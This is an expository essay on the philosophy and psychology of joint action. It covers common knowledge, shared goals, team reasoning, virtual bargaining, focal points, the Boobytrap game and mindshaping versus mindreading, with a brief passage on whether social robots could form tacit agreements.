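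Blomberg (2016), in *Common Knowledge and Reductionism about Shared Agency*, notes that philosophers have mostly taken the common knowledge condition for granted. He thinks reductionists, who explain acting together in the terms we already use for individual action, should drop it.

Blomberg denies that common knowledge makes people jointly responsible for what they do, or ensures that they treat each other as partners and not as tools. A case of Ludwig's also counts against the second idea. Each of two mafiosi from rival families has orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Each plans to lure the other to the same deserted lot, and all of this is common knowledge between them, yet they hardly treat each other as partners.

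Another argument relies on the principle that nobody should intend what they believe to be impossible. Schönherr gives the example of two people who each intend to build a house of cards together. One of them wrongly believes that his partner thinks he wants to play blackjack, so he expects his partner to give up on the house of cards. It therefore makes no sense for him to go on intending to build it.

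Blomberg answers with a case where such a mistake does no harm. Hector and Celia are building a tower of blocks. Hector wrongly believes that Celia thinks he only wants to cover the top of each block she places. Covering her blocks builds the tower, so he has no reason to expect her to stop, and both can rationally carry on without common knowledge of what they intend.

Blomberg finds one argument for the common knowledge condition intuitively compelling, but he says it relies on premises reductionists can't use. The argument may be related to a view he examines in *Practical knowledge and acting together* (2018), that people who do something intentionally must know they are doing it. If the same is true of groups, people who intentionally act together must know they are doing so. In *An Account of Boeschian Cooperative Behaviour* (2015), he argues that either common knowledge is unnecessary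 or the reductionists' theory fails to capture what it is to act together intentionally.

Schönherr goes further and argues that common knowledge would sometimes prevent people from acting together. In one example, Sarah goes jogging with Bob only because she believes he would keep going if it rained. He would actually give up at once, but the weather stays sunny and they have a good run. In another example, two people travel from Baltimore to Philadelphia together. One thinks they are both going on to New York, and the other thinks they are both going on to Ocean City. Each would have flown directly to their own destination if they had known this.

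An obvious objection is that the travellers can't correctly say what they are doing together. If asked why they are on the bus, one would say "because we're going to New York" and the other "because we're going to Ocean City", and both would be wrong. Schönherr replies that people can be mistaken about why they act and still act intentionally. The jogging example is more convincing because Sarah and Bob do both intend to go jogging. Few people know exactly when a partner would give up, so joint action would be rare if mistakes about this ruled it out.

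Sarah still needed to believe that Bob would persist, even though the belief was false. A defender of the demanding view would be right to call this luck, but she and Bob still went jogging together.

### What young children can do

Children begin to act with others around their first birthday. They tidy up toys with an adult, bounce a ball on a trampoline together, or take turns pulling handles to make a toy dog sing. Their ability to think about beliefs, desires and intentions, often called theory of mind, develops over several years. Some psychologists believe acting with others helps it develop.

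Butterfill (2011), in *Joint Action and Development*, argues that if joint action helps children come to understand minds, their first joint actions can't depend on the kind of shared intention that Bratman describes. Bratman's partners have intentions about each other's intentions, which requires some understanding of how intentions work in planning. Children would then already need much of the understanding that joint action is supposed to help them acquire.

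The experiments in Butterfill's *Joint Action* notes give mixed evidence about how well young children coordinate with a partner. In one study, 14-month-olds could get into position and take a toy when an adult pushed it up out of a cylinder. When they had to hold the cylinder up for the adult, they often dropped it just as the adult reached for the toy. But if the adult stopped playing, they tried to get the adult to start again. In another study, three- and five-year-olds planned ahead when working alone, but only seven-year-olds took a partner's actions into account. Other researchers found that three-year-olds can learn to do this in some circumstances. The psychologist Malinda Carpenter thinks that even one-year-olds understand enough about other people's goals and intentions to meet Bratman's conditions.

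Bratman replies that the complicated intentions may be only implicit, and show up in habits such as being annoyed with oneself for letting a partner down. He adds that his conditions are only meant to be sufficient, so children may act together in some other way. Butterfill agrees there may be more than one kind of joint action, and describes a simpler kind based on what he calls a shared goal.

In his example, Amin and Bertram move a large barrel into a boat. They have a shared goal because

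- each of them acts to get the barrel into the boat;
- each can pick out the other person involved;
- each expects the other to act towards the same goal; and
- each expects the barrel to end up in the boat through their combined efforts.

These expectations don't have to amount to knowledge. They are about what the other's actions aim at, so Amin doesn't have to think about Bertram's intentions. But a shared goal only helps people coordinate their actions, not plan or bargain. Butterfill accepts that people generally have to keep track of each other's intentions to coordinate their plans when the task is new, the circumstances are unusual or the partner is unfamiliar.

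Blomberg's *Shared Goals and Development* (2015) gives a counterexample to show that these expectations don't always lead people to choose methods suited to acting with a partner. Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia have since looked for an account that doesn't depend on particular mental states, in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly* (2022). Butterfill's notes suggest one way to do this, which is to treat an outcome as a collective goal of people's actions if those actions are coordinated and coordination of that type normally makes the outcome more likely. One could recognise such a goal without knowing what goes on inside the agents.

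### Two rescuers and a beam

Imagine two rescuers, Ines and Tarik, find a man trapped behind a heavy beam after an earthquake. They share no language, and neither can lift the beam alone. Each takes one end, they nod to each other, and they lift. Ines thinks Tarik is the man's brother, and Tarik thinks Ines is a firefighter on duty. In fact, he is a passing stranger and she is a neighbour.

Butterfill's conditions are the easiest to meet here. Both rescuers are trying to raise the beam, each can see the other trying, and each expects the beam to rise because of what they both do. Their false beliefs make no difference because they aren't about the goal or the partner's part in reaching it.

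They can meet Bratman's conditions too. Each intends that they lift the beam, relies on the other's intention to lift it, and adjusts to keep it level. If one stopped, the other would too, because neither could lift the beam alone. They are wrong only about each other's reasons, which can differ as much as the house painters' reasons do.

Now suppose that Ines also wrongly believes that Tarik thinks she only wants to clear the doorway. They no longer have common knowledge of what they intend, so they fail the strict version of the condition. But clearing the doorway takes the same lift, so she has no reason to let go, just as Hector has no reason to stop stacking blocks. It would be strange to say that Ines and Tarik are no longer acting together, which supports Blomberg's case for dropping the condition.

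On Gilbert's view, the nod matters most. If it openly expresses that both are ready to commit themselves, Tarik owes it to Ines not to walk off, even though he isn't the man's brother. What they have committed to is less clear. Patty and Fred both understood that either could stop at any time, but a nod can't settle whether Tarik may leave once the beam is up or must stay until the man is free. He and Ines might have an unspoken agreement about this, or they might each assume something different.

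Once the beam is up, Ines and Tarik rest it on some rubble, and he steadies it while she crawls underneath to pull the man out. She does this only because she believes a brother would stay through an aftershock. Tarik would run, but no aftershock comes and all three get out safely. As in Schönherr's lucky jog, they rescue the man together, even though she would never have gone under the beam if she had known what Tarik would do. Her mistake about his reasons was harmless while they were lifting, but it became dangerous when she relied on it to predict how long he would stay. Learning that he was a stranger would have corrected the mistake, but it wouldn't have told her whether he would run.

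## Tacit agreement

If Ines and Tarik had shared a language, they could have agreed on how long he would hold the beam. But people who do share a language still leave most such things unsaid. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* (Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan, 2022) gives the example of two people walking to a coffee shop together. They never say that they will keep the same pace, or that they won't hop, walk backwards or stop without warning, but either of them would owe the other an explanation for doing otherwise. How people reach such agreements is surprisingly hard to explain, even when their interests are the same.

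### A circle in the easiest game

In Hi-Lo, two players earn something only if they make the same choice, and both earn more by matching on High than on Low. Nearly everyone chooses High, but a player who tries to justify this by predicting the partner's choice reasons in a circle. Each player has a reason to choose High only if the other is likely to choose it, and the same is true of Low. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, conclude that the standard assumptions of game theory give neither player a reason to prefer High.

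Trying harder to predict the partner's choice in Hi-Lo doesn't help, because that choice depends on what the partner expects the player to do. Caring about the partner's payoff doesn't help either, because the two payoffs are always equal, so the player still ranks the outcomes the same way.

High has the higher expected payoff for a player who treats the partner's two options as equally likely, but Gold and Colman object that the partner does not choose at random. If the argument is sound, the partner can use it too and will certainly choose High, so the player was wrong to assume even odds. Two ideal reasoners who know each other to be ideal therefore cannot use the argument. Ordinary people who think only a step or two ahead still can, since each may assume the partner has thought about the game less than they have. As in the email game, complete insight into each other's reasoning creates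 a difficulty that players with slightly less insight can avoid.

However, even odds don't help people choose when every successful match is equally good, and such cases are common in everyday life. Chater and colleagues describe an author who hands a colleague her new book. He has to work out whether it is a present or only something to look at, and she has to predict how he will take it. Either interpretation is fine if they share it. She could wave the book about casually to suggest he should only glance at it, but the hint works only if they both interpret it the same way.

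### Focal points and conventions

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people when and where they would go to meet someone in New York on a given day if the two could not communicate. The most popular answer was midday at Grand Central Station (Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues, *Unwritten rules*, 2014). Schelling called such an answer a focal point. People who must match each other's choices without talking pick it because it stands out.

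A focal point can differ from the first answer that comes to mind. Pérez-Zapata and Apperly's *Mindshaping, Coordination, and Intuitive Alignment* describes a 1994 study in which students had to name the same positive number as a partner, and 40% said 1. When other students just had to name a number, 7 was the most common answer and 1 came fourth. Such a difference appeared in only 4 of the study's 20 questions, so the effect was less general than Schelling's theory suggests.

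An option can also stand out because people chose it before. David Lewis based his account of conventions on this kind of precedent. He defines a convention as a regular way of behaving that people follow because they expect others to, although a different one would have worked if everyone had followed it. Driving on the left is the usual example. Chater and colleagues mention a Yorkshire fishing village where anyone could reserve a pile of driftwood by putting two stones on it.

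Focal points and conventions require little knowledge of the other agent's mind, but the agents must share either a sense of what stands out or a past. Margaret Gilbert objects that an option's standing out gives a player no reason to choose it unless the partner will choose it too, and the partner needs the same assurance. Her objection holds in new situations but not for established conventions, because drivers, like Lederman's baker, can rely on what others have done before.

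### Asking what "we" should do

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that players can ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?", which they can't answer without first predicting the other player's choice. In this approach, called team reasoning, each player looks for the combination of choices that is best for the pair and does their part of it. One of the four combinations in Hi-Lo is plainly the best, so each player chooses High. In "The Hi-Lo Paradox", from *Beyond Individual Choice*, Bacharach (2006) proposed that people who see themselves as members of a group take its common goal as their reason to act.

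Bacharach and Sugden disagree about how people act when a partner may not reason as a team. Bacharach holds that people come to see a problem in terms of "we" without choosing to, and then do what is best for the pair. In the prisoner's dilemma, one-sided cooperation gives the pair 5 in total and mutual defection only 2. A team reasoner who adds up the payoffs should therefore cooperate even with a partner who is certain to defect, and end up with nothing. Sugden rejects this and holds that people reason as a team only when everyone stands to gain and they have some assurance that the others will do the same. In his later work he also allows a team to settle on any convention that benefits everyone, even if another would be better. Two players could then reason as a team and both choose Low, so this version no longer explains why people choose High.

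Some experiments suggest that a visible common goal changes behaviour. In *Team reasoning*, Graf Lambsdorff, Giamattei and colleagues (2018) studied the centipede game, in which two players take turns either ending the game to their own advantage or letting it continue to their joint benefit. Players cooperated more when the game was presented as two footballers trying to score together, and the researchers found much the same in a beer garden during the 2014 World Cup. But more cooperation doesn't show how the players reasoned. In *Focal Points Revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2016) note that team reasoning could explain much of the data from coordination games, but that there is also a more conventional explanation, in which each player gives the best reply to a rough guess about the other.

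Team reasoning also doesn't specify the team's goal when its members want different things. One possible goal is to maximize the sum of their payoffs, but people may refuse to act on it.

### Virtual bargaining

In *Virtual bargaining* (2014), the psychologists Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater try to derive the group's aim from its members' aims. They propose that people work out what they would agree to if they could talk, and then do their part. Under Misyak and colleagues' definitions, a player does this in three steps.

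1. List the feasible agreements. An agreement is feasible if neither player's most profitable way of breaking it would harm the other.
2. Find the one that bargaining would reach. Misyak and Chater borrow a rule from John Nash: for each agreement, work out how much each player gains compared with having no agreement, multiply the gains, and take the agreement with the largest product.
3. Play one's part in it, provided that it is obvious to both players that this is what they would agree to. If it isn't obvious, they have to talk.

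The rule selects High in Hi-Lo, but it doesn't always select the option with the largest total payoff. Suppose two players get nothing unless they match, and they can match on an option that pays one of them 10 and the other 1, or on an option that pays them 5 each. The first option has the larger sum (11 against 10), but the rule selects the equal split because its product is larger (25 against 10). The player who would get 1 from the first option is also unlikely to agree to it.

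Virtual bargains, like real ones, can favour one side. Chater and colleagues imagine two people at a small restaurant table by the sea. They must sit opposite each other, so either one has the full view and the other has none, or both take the side chairs and get half a view. Two friends will probably take the side chairs. A chief executive and a new employee may both move, without a word, to the seats that favour the chief executive. A harder case is two business rivals, one of whom lives far inland and hasn't seen the sea for years, which might win that person the better chair in a negotiation. Each has looked into the other's background, but neither knows that the other has done so. If the inland visitor goes straight to the best chair, the other will be taken aback, because a virtual bargain can rest only on what is in the open between them.

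### The Boobytrap game

Misyak and Chater designed a game in which virtual bargaining and Nash equilibrium lead to different choices. It is a prisoner's dilemma with a third option, setting a boobytrap. This has the same effects as cooperating, except that the player who sets the trap loses 1 point and a partner who defects loses 100.

| Boobytrap game | Cooperate | Defect | Boobytrap |
|---|---|---|---|
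| Cooperate | 30, 30 | 10, 40 | 30, 29 |
| Defect | 40, 10 | 20, 20 | −100, 9 |
| Boobytrap | 29, 30 | 9, −100 | 29, 29 |

Cooperating gives a player 1 more than setting a trap, whatever the partner does, so a player who looks only for the best reply never sets a trap. If neither player sets traps, the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma again, and its only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 20.

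Virtual bargaining gives a different answer. An agreement to cooperate isn't feasible, because either player could defect, raising their own payoff from 30 to 40 and cutting their partner's to 10. An agreement that both set traps is feasible, because a player who breaks it does best by cooperating, which avoids the deduction for setting a trap and still leaves the partner with 29. Each player gains 9 over mutual defection, so the product of their gains is 81.

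The players can do better still if each sets a trap with a small probability q and otherwise cooperates. A defecting partner then gets 40(1 − q) − 100q on average, which is less than the 30 from cooperating if q is above 1/14, or about 7%. With q just above this, each player averages about 29.9 and the product of the gains rises to nearly 99.

Eighteen students at the University of Warwick played the game for money, with a new anonymous partner each time. They defected 92.5% of the time in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma but 8.9% in the Boobytrap game, where they cooperated 69.4% of the time and set traps 21.7%. Mutual defection, the Nash prediction, never occurred in the Boobytrap game. Given how the others played, a defector could expect about 8 points and a cooperator about 28.

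The students had already played 80 rounds of smaller versions, but their fear of traps did not come only from that experience. The first time one player could defect and the other could set a trap, fewer than a quarter defected, compared with 72% in their first prisoner's dilemma.

It is less clear why anyone set traps that lowered their own payoff. Some students may have enjoyed seeing a defector lose, and some may have made mistakes. Misyak and Chater suggest ways to distinguish these explanations from virtual bargaining. If a coin decided what the partner did, a virtual bargainer would have no one to bargain with and would set fewer traps, whereas a spiteful player would keep setting them. They also suggest a milder trap that leaves the defector with 25, which players would have to set more than two thirds of the time to deter defection. If traps were only mistakes, players would never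 set them more often than they cooperate, because setting a trap always lowers their payoff. Until someone runs these tests on more than 18 people, the experiment is better evidence against the Nash prediction than for virtual bargaining.

Gold and Colman raise a more basic objection, borrowing the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. The players have promised nothing, so it is unclear why either should do what they would have agreed to do. This is not a serious problem in Hi-Lo, because a player who thinks the partner will probably keep the imagined agreement does best to keep it too. The agreement only has to serve as a prediction. In the Boobytrap game, a player who is sure that the partner will set a trap earns 1 more by not setting one. There the agreement has to count as a reason in itself, and the theory doesn't explain why it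 would. Most of the students cooperated and left the traps to others, which suggests that many of them did not treat the agreement as a reason.

### A die used as a traffic light

Often several agreements would work equally well. *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans* (Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues, 2024) studied how people settle on one of them over time. Pairs of strangers played 30 rounds without communicating. In each round, both chose at the same time whether to press a button that took about 2 points from their partner and gave them to the presser. If exactly one pressed, both also received about 5 points, leaving the presser with about 7 and the partner with about 3. If neither pressed, they got 1 each, and if both pressed, they got nothing or lost a point.

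Each player had a colour, red or blue, and before every round both players saw the roll of a coloured die. They could use the die as a signal and press only when it showed their own colour. They could just as well press only on their partner's colour, take turns, or let one player press every time.

In the first experiment, which had 125 participants, the die could also come up yellow, and the exact payoffs changed from round to round. Players pressed in about 72% of rounds when the die showed their own colour, 58% when it was yellow and 45% when it showed their partner's colour. The share of pairs in which exactly one player pressed rose from 47.5% in the first round to 67.8% in the last. Pressing at random would give 50%.

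The researchers fitted a model to each player's choices. The model keeps a running count for each colour, and for odd and even rounds. Each count goes up by one when the partner presses in that kind of round and down by one when the partner doesn't. The higher the count, the less likely the model is to press. For example, if the partner has pressed in three red rounds and not pressed in one, the red count is 2, and a player who attends only to colour, with a weight of 1, presses in the next red round with probability 0.12.

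The model predicted 67.0% of choices correctly, and the best alternative, a simple model of learning from rewards, predicted 61.5%. A second experiment with 133 participants used fixed payoffs and simpler dice, and the gap widened, with 73.6% predicted correctly against 59.7%. In that experiment, 29 pairs played complementary strategies for most of the game. Nine of them used the colours and nine took turns. In the other 11, one player always pressed and the other never did, so the second player earned less than half as much.

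These results show that people can reach a joint plan by watching each other. They are weaker evidence for virtual bargaining, because the model doesn't include an imagined negotiation. The rival model also learned only the overall reward from pressing, and couldn't respond to the colour of the die or take turns. Some of the difference between the models may therefore come from the information each one had.

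### When the parties differ on what is obvious or fair

Virtual bargaining seems to spare people from having to model each other's minds. A player asks what two people in their position would agree to, without having to work out what the partner thinks the player thinks. *Rational Coordination Without Beliefs* argues that a player can rationally find the best solution to a game like Hi-Lo while ignoring the partner's beliefs. Guala (2018), in *Coordination, team reasoning, and solution thinking*, holds that people look for the solution first and that their shared beliefs result from this search.

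But a virtual bargainer still needs to know what the partner wants and how strong the partner's position is. The partner must also look for the same bargain and be willing to keep it, which rules out a partner that chooses by flipping a coin. This is a requirement on how the partner decides, though a much weaker one than the demanding view imposes. In effect, the player models a bargain instead of the partner's actual reasoning, and this works only if the partner uses much the same model.

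Groups often differ in what they find obvious. Pérez-Zapata and Apperly summarise nine studies, with 1,148 people in all, of pure coordination games, in which players only have to give the same answer. Six- and seven-year-olds completing a sentence about what one would find in a garden mostly chose a bird, while adults mostly chose a tree. When Chileans had to name the same city as another Chilean, 94% said Santiago. South Africans paired with each other mainly chose Cape Town (42%) or Johannesburg (37%), so a Chilean and a South African who gave these answers would not match.

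People seem to adjust their answers when a partner may not share their background. When the partner could come from anywhere in the world, 52% of the Chileans and 64% of the South Africans named New York, which nobody in either group had named for a compatriot. At those rates, a Chilean and a South African would both name New York about one time in three, roughly as often as two South Africans match when answering for a compatriot. In another study, British participants and a group from 30 other countries could each predict the other group's answers better than the overlap between the groups' answers would explain.

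Pérez-Zapata and Apperly argue that team reasoning and virtual bargaining can't account for these results on their own. Under both theories, players should choose the option that stands out for the two of them, but neither theory explains why the same option stands out for both. Pérez-Zapata and Apperly attribute this to a long history of successful dealings with similar people. The players needed to know what kind of person their partner was, but they didn't need insight into any individual mind.

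Disagreement about fairness is harder to repair, since each side may see the other's answer and still reject it. Even theorists disagree about what rational bargainers would accept. David Gauthier's original rule, as Le Pargneux (2025) describes it in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, minimizes the largest concession anyone makes, measured as the share of their best possible outcome that they give up. Suppose two people can divide the gains from a joint project as 10 and 0, 0 and 10, 8 and 5, or 6 and 6. Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of the two gains, picks 8 and 5 (40, against 36 for 6 and 6). Gauthier's picks 6 and 6, because each person gives up 40% of their best outcome, whereas under 8 and 5 one of them gives up 50%. Two people who both want only what is fair could therefore act on different bargains.

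The imagined bargain can also fail when people misjudge each other's wishes. Chater and colleagues describe a party where every student would rather watch a film than drink, but each believes the others want to drink heavily. Each works out what the group would agree to, so they all drink. Talking might not help if nobody dares to speak against what seems to be the general view. People also sometimes blame a failed bargain on bad faith. A manager who can't follow an engineer's explanation may think the engineer is showing off, when the engineer only assumed they had the same background.

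### Precedent and social robots

Misyak and colleagues reply that people rarely have to work out an agreement from scratch. Suppose a singer and her support band play their first concert together. She thinks most of the audience came for her, and the band thinks an even split is only fair. They talk it over and divide the money equally. They don't need to negotiate again before the next concert, and either side would be outraged if the other asked for more afterwards. The first division can settle later ones even if it wasn't the fairest, as long as both sides remember it.

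This is a good reply for people who deal with each other often, but a precedent has to fit the new case. If the third concert is in a stadium that only the singer could fill, she may say that the old split was for small clubs. Misyak and colleagues accept that a new situation may resemble several conflicting precedents, and that people may then have to bargain, silently or aloud, over which to follow.

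*How could we make a social robot?* (Chater, 2023) compares the process of forming tacit agreements to case law, in which each judgment draws on earlier ones and guides later ones. Chater thinks languages and social norms developed this way, and that a robot able to work with people as an equal would have to take part in the same process. It would need to imagine the agreements that people would reach with it, including brief ones about what a gesture means.

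He describes an experiment that shows how quickly such agreements can change. Three boxes each hide either a banana, which earns both players points, or a scorpion, which loses them points. One player, the sender, sees what is inside and can put one token on a box. The other, the receiver, then decides which boxes to open. If both know there is one banana, the sender marks it. If both know there are two bananas and one scorpion, senders typically switch at once to marking the scorpion, and receivers open the other two boxes. They do this with a new partner every time, so they can't have learned it from each other. If the receiver may open only one box, senders go back to marking a banana. Senders also reverse the token's meaning much less often when they know the receiver hasn't been told how many bananas there are.

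Chater points out that even enemies could understand the token this way. Each could work out what it would mean between cooperating players, while expecting the other to use it to deceive. Virtual bargaining can therefore give two parties a shared meaning even if neither trusts the other to be honest.

Chater sees two main obstacles for a machine. Nobody has a complete theory of bargaining to program into it, and it lacks the shared biology and upbringing that let people assume others know and reason much as they do. An AI system would have to be given this background or learn it. He concluded that social robots were very far off, but he based this largely on the mistakes of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which are weak evidence about current systems. His argument about shared background is more durable. He grants that language models can pick up existing conventions from text, and human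 writing records many of them, including what people in Chile or South Africa are likely to find obvious. But it doesn't record how a particular singer and her band split the money last week, so a machine that manages their next concert will need to have been told or to have been present.

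## Social norms that make people predictable

Tacit agreement works best between people who find the same things obvious, as people who grow up together usually do. Some philosophers think this likeness is the main reason people can cooperate with partners whose minds they know little about. They think cooperation depends more on mindshaping than on mindreading. Mindreading means attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others to predict or explain what they do. Mindshaping covers the teaching, imitation, norms and sanctions that make people alike and therefore easier to predict. The philosopher Matteo Mameli coined the word in 2001, and Tadeusz Zawidzki has since built a theory of human cooperation on the idea.

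### Zawidzki's argument

No other primate comes close to humans in carrying out large, long-term projects with unfamiliar partners. Zawidzki argues in the 2026 lecture *What Is Mindshaping?* that the usual explanation, that humans are much better at working out each other's thoughts, can't be the whole explanation.

1. Any behaviour fits indefinitely many combinations of beliefs and desires. In an example from Peters (2018), in *The complementarity of mindshaping and mindreading*, someone who raises a hand may want to greet a friend, hail a taxi or call a waiter. Each combination also fits many behaviours, since a person who wants a taxi might whistle instead.
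2. To find the right combination by inference alone, an observer would have to rule out the others, and nobody has time for that in the middle of a conversation or a hunt.
3. People nevertheless coordinate quickly, even with strangers.
4. So something must narrow down what others are likely to think and do before anyone tries to interpret them.

Zawidzki thinks that close imitation, teaching, norms and the stories people tell about themselves make people more predictable by narrowing how they behave. This shaping starts at birth and continues through life as people adjust their behaviour to fit roles that others recognise. A waiter takes a customer's raised hand as a request for service because both have learned what customers do. In his 2013 book, which Huebner reviewed in *Mindshaping* (2013), Zawidzki writes that prediction became manageable "by making targets of interpretation easier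 to interpret", rather than by giving interpreters a better theory of the mind.

The stag hunt shows how much this could help. If nine in ten hunters in a village have learned to turn up when they say they will, a hunter can expect 3.6 from joining a neighbour he knows nothing else about, compared with 3 from hunting hare. In the prisoner's dilemma, where prediction alone doesn't help, a norm has to work like a contract, penalising defection by more than the defector gains. The penalty could be a fine, a bad reputation or the player's own discomfort. Huebner and Zawidzki both think people find many kinds of conformity rewarding for their own sake, which would help explain why some people tip in a town they will never visit again.

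Critics have questioned two of the steps. In Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?*, the philosopher Pierre Jacob denies that an observer has to rule out every alternative. His example is a well-known test for children, in which a puppet called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and another puppet moves it to a box. Children are asked where Sally will look, and the correct answer is the basket. Zawidzki points out that somebody may have told Sally about the move. Jacob replies that an observer can be entitled to a belief about Sally without considering this, just as people are entitled to trust their eyes without first checking that their eyes are reliable.

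Jacob's argument is a good answer to a sceptic, but a quick guess is useful to a partner only if it is usually right, and the argument doesn't explain why it would be. If people had little in common, their quick guesses would often be wrong.

Peters objects to the last step, arguing that stereotypes could narrow down the possibilities without any mindshaping, because people form many of them by noticing what members of a group are like. His argument works for some behaviour. Anyone can learn by watching that hungry people look for food, which they do without needing a norm. The argument works less well for the customer's raised hand. An observer can learn that rule by watching too, but the rule exists only because customers have been copying each other.

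### Living up to what one says

According to Peters, Victoria McGeer, another philosopher who defends mindshaping, holds that people who state a belief or an aim commit themselves to living up to it. Suppose an engineer tells her colleagues that a bridge is unsafe and then drives across it. They will probably demand an explanation. If they only wanted to predict her behavior, they would just conclude that she didn't believe what she said. McGeer takes such criticism as a sign that people talk about beliefs and desires mainly to regulate each other, and only secondarily to predict each other.

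People also regulate themselves in this way. McGeer writes that she can govern her own actions "in ways that fit with the claims" she makes, but not anyone else's. When a person says she wants to finish a job by Friday, she reports a fact about her mind and also sets herself a standard. She can make the statement true by working late on Thursday. Peters cites some studies in which people mistakenly believed they had made certain decisions and then acted in line with those decisions.

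If McGeer is right, people can reliably say what they will do even if they have poor access to their own minds. This is an advantage for the modest view, because a partner can plan around what someone says without knowing how she came to say it. A person can commit alone to doing what she says, so this requires less than Gilbert's joint commitments do.

Peters replies that listeners still have to read the speaker's mind. If a woman says that a plan will work but looks unconvinced, they won't treat her as committed to believing it. He is probably right about beliefs, but promises are different. If a neighbour looks doubtful when he promises to return a ladder on Friday, that is a reason not to lend it to him. Once he has borrowed it, though, he still has to return it on Friday.

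### Whether people must read minds to shape them

Zawidzki regards a problem he calls bootstrapping as the main challenge to his theory. If people shape each other to meet expectations, they seem to need a way to tell what those expectations are and whether others meet them. That ability looks like mindreading, which his theory says mindshaping makes possible.

Teaching is a good test because people often describe it as finding out what a pupil doesn't know. Fitzpatrick notes in *Mindshaping in nonhuman great apes* that animal researchers define it more simply. An animal teaches if it does something only in front of a naive individual, at some disadvantage to itself, and that individual learns better as a result. Ants, meerkats and some birds meet this definition, and nobody thinks ants have theories about what other ants believe. Chimpanzee mothers in the Republic of Congo give their young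 the tools they use to fish for termites. Some bring two sets to the nest, or split a tool lengthwise to make a second one.

Chimpanzees sometimes imitate behavior that has no apparent use. Researchers introduced two females to a zoo group whose females habitually walked with their arms crossed, which slowed them down. One of the newcomers soon adopted the walk, and she later seemed better integrated into the group than the other. Two animals are too few to show that the walk made the difference. It is also hard to use apes to test whether shaping works without mindreading, because in experiments they anticipate what someone with a false belief will do. Fitzpatrick thinks it is still unclear whether they understand beliefs as people do or only keep track of what others have seen.

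Jacob raises a related problem without trying to settle it. If mindshaping does not rely on mindreading, it may shape only behaviour and leave minds as varied as before. He quotes the philosopher W. V. Quine, who compared people who grow up with the same language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with twigs that grow differently inside. This is a serious problem for a theory of how people come to understand minds, but it matters less for cooperation, because a partner who needs to know only what the others will do can rely on their shared patterns of behaviour.

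Peters argues that mindreading and mindshaping depend on each other. He cites a 1975 experiment in which adults repeatedly told some children that they should be tidy and others that they already were. The children whom adults called tidy dropped much less litter, and the change lasted. The others improved only a little and soon went back to littering. Other studies found that teachers' expectations changed pupils most when the teachers held those expectations with certainty. Peters concludes that shaping works best when the shaper sincerely believes what she says about the other person and the other person can tell. He thinks that forming this belief and recognizing that it is sincere both require mindreading.

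The littering experiment supports only half of this. The children may well have had to believe that the adults meant what they said. But the adults called them tidy because the experiment required it, not because they had found them to be tidy, so even a false statement can influence someone if it sounds sincere.

The bootstrapping problem may therefore have a gradual solution. Huebner describes evidence that infants treat hands, boxes and teddy bears alike as things that pursue goals efficiently. This lets infants predict simple actions without any idea of what a belief is, and it would be enough for them to start copying others. Huebner suggests that these basic abilities led to language, that language made richer kinds of mindshaping possible, and that the ability to attribute complicated beliefs came last. He admits that establishing this order would take a great deal of work. If it is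 roughly correct, Zawidzki could be right about how mindreading began, while Peters is right that mindreading and mindshaping now support each other in adults.

Most of this evidence is indirect. *Mindshaping and strategic learning*, a 2025 chapter, presents a mathematical model of how members of a social network influence each other, as a basis for laboratory experiments that could measure mindshaping.

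### Mindreading as a kind of coordination

The contrast between reading minds and making them alike may be too sharp. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) argue in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* that people who read minds well are already coordinating with others. The evidence always fits more than one account of what someone is thinking, and people aren't perfectly rational, so a mindreader always has to fill gaps with assumptions. Skilled mindreaders choose assumptions that others, including the person they are trying to understand, would find plausible and appropriate.

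Apperly and colleagues compare mindreading to buying a present. Bruno is choosing a birthday gift for his boss, Tulip, on behalf of the whole office. He thinks of opera tickets and a wine-tasting class. He is confident she would enjoy the class more, but it would draw attention to her fondness for alcohol in front of colleagues who don't drink, so he buys the tickets. Similarly, a mindreader rules out what a person couldn't be thinking, considers the possibilities that past conversations bring to mind, and picks the one that people would find most fitting. Someone who has learned to do this with others can also do it alone, which is why Apperly and colleagues call the coordination asynchronous.

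In one study, people interpreted a picture of a father talking with his daughter. Without any context, 60% of a group of 20 young adults thought he was focused on what she was saying, and 20% thought he was worried about news he had to give her. When another group read that he had invited her out to tell her he was divorcing her mother, 80% chose the worried interpretation. Adults in their fifties were more likely than the young adults to see him as angry and annoyed. A mindreader who didn't know about this age difference would misjudge how one of the groups sees the scene.

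In a larger study, 2,612 adolescents and adults answered questions about nine stories by young people from varied backgrounds. The storytellers decided which answers were correct. Participants did better when they resembled the storyteller, as one would expect if mindreading relies on a shared background. But resemblance mattered least for the best mindreaders, who seem to have been able to adopt other people's assumptions.

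The account works poorly when people have something to hide. Suppose a neighbour borrows a ladder and never means to return it. If the whole street discussed her intentions, everyone might agree that she will bring it back on Friday, and she would say so herself. A lender who shares this opinion has read her mind as others would, but he still loses his ladder. Apperly and colleagues accept that the best assumptions depend on the mindreader's goal. In a social dilemma, his goal is to find out whether he can trust someone, so he needs to know that person's real intentions, even if everyone else accepts a different interpretation.

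### Societies that discourage talk about other minds

Many people in the Pacific say that it is impossible, or at least extremely difficult, to know what others think or feel. In 2008, the anthropologists Joel Robbins and Alan Rumsey called this the doctrine of the opacity of other minds. *Opacity of other minds, empathy and ‘mindreading’ in Samoa* (Mayer 2012) quotes a passage in which they ask whether people could cooperate without mindreading (working out what others think). They add that many people in the Pacific appear to answer yes, at least in how they talk about their lives.

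The Korowai of Indonesian Papua number about 4,000 and used to live scattered through the forest, partly so that nobody could tell anyone else what to do. When someone asks a Korowai what another person is planning, a common reply is "She has her own thoughts!" Rupert Stasch, in *Anarchists for the State*, interprets this reply as being about authority as well as knowledge, because it leaves the other person free to decide and to speak for herself. The Korowai valued cooperation in which one person "fulfils" what another has said, but out of goodwill rather than obedience.

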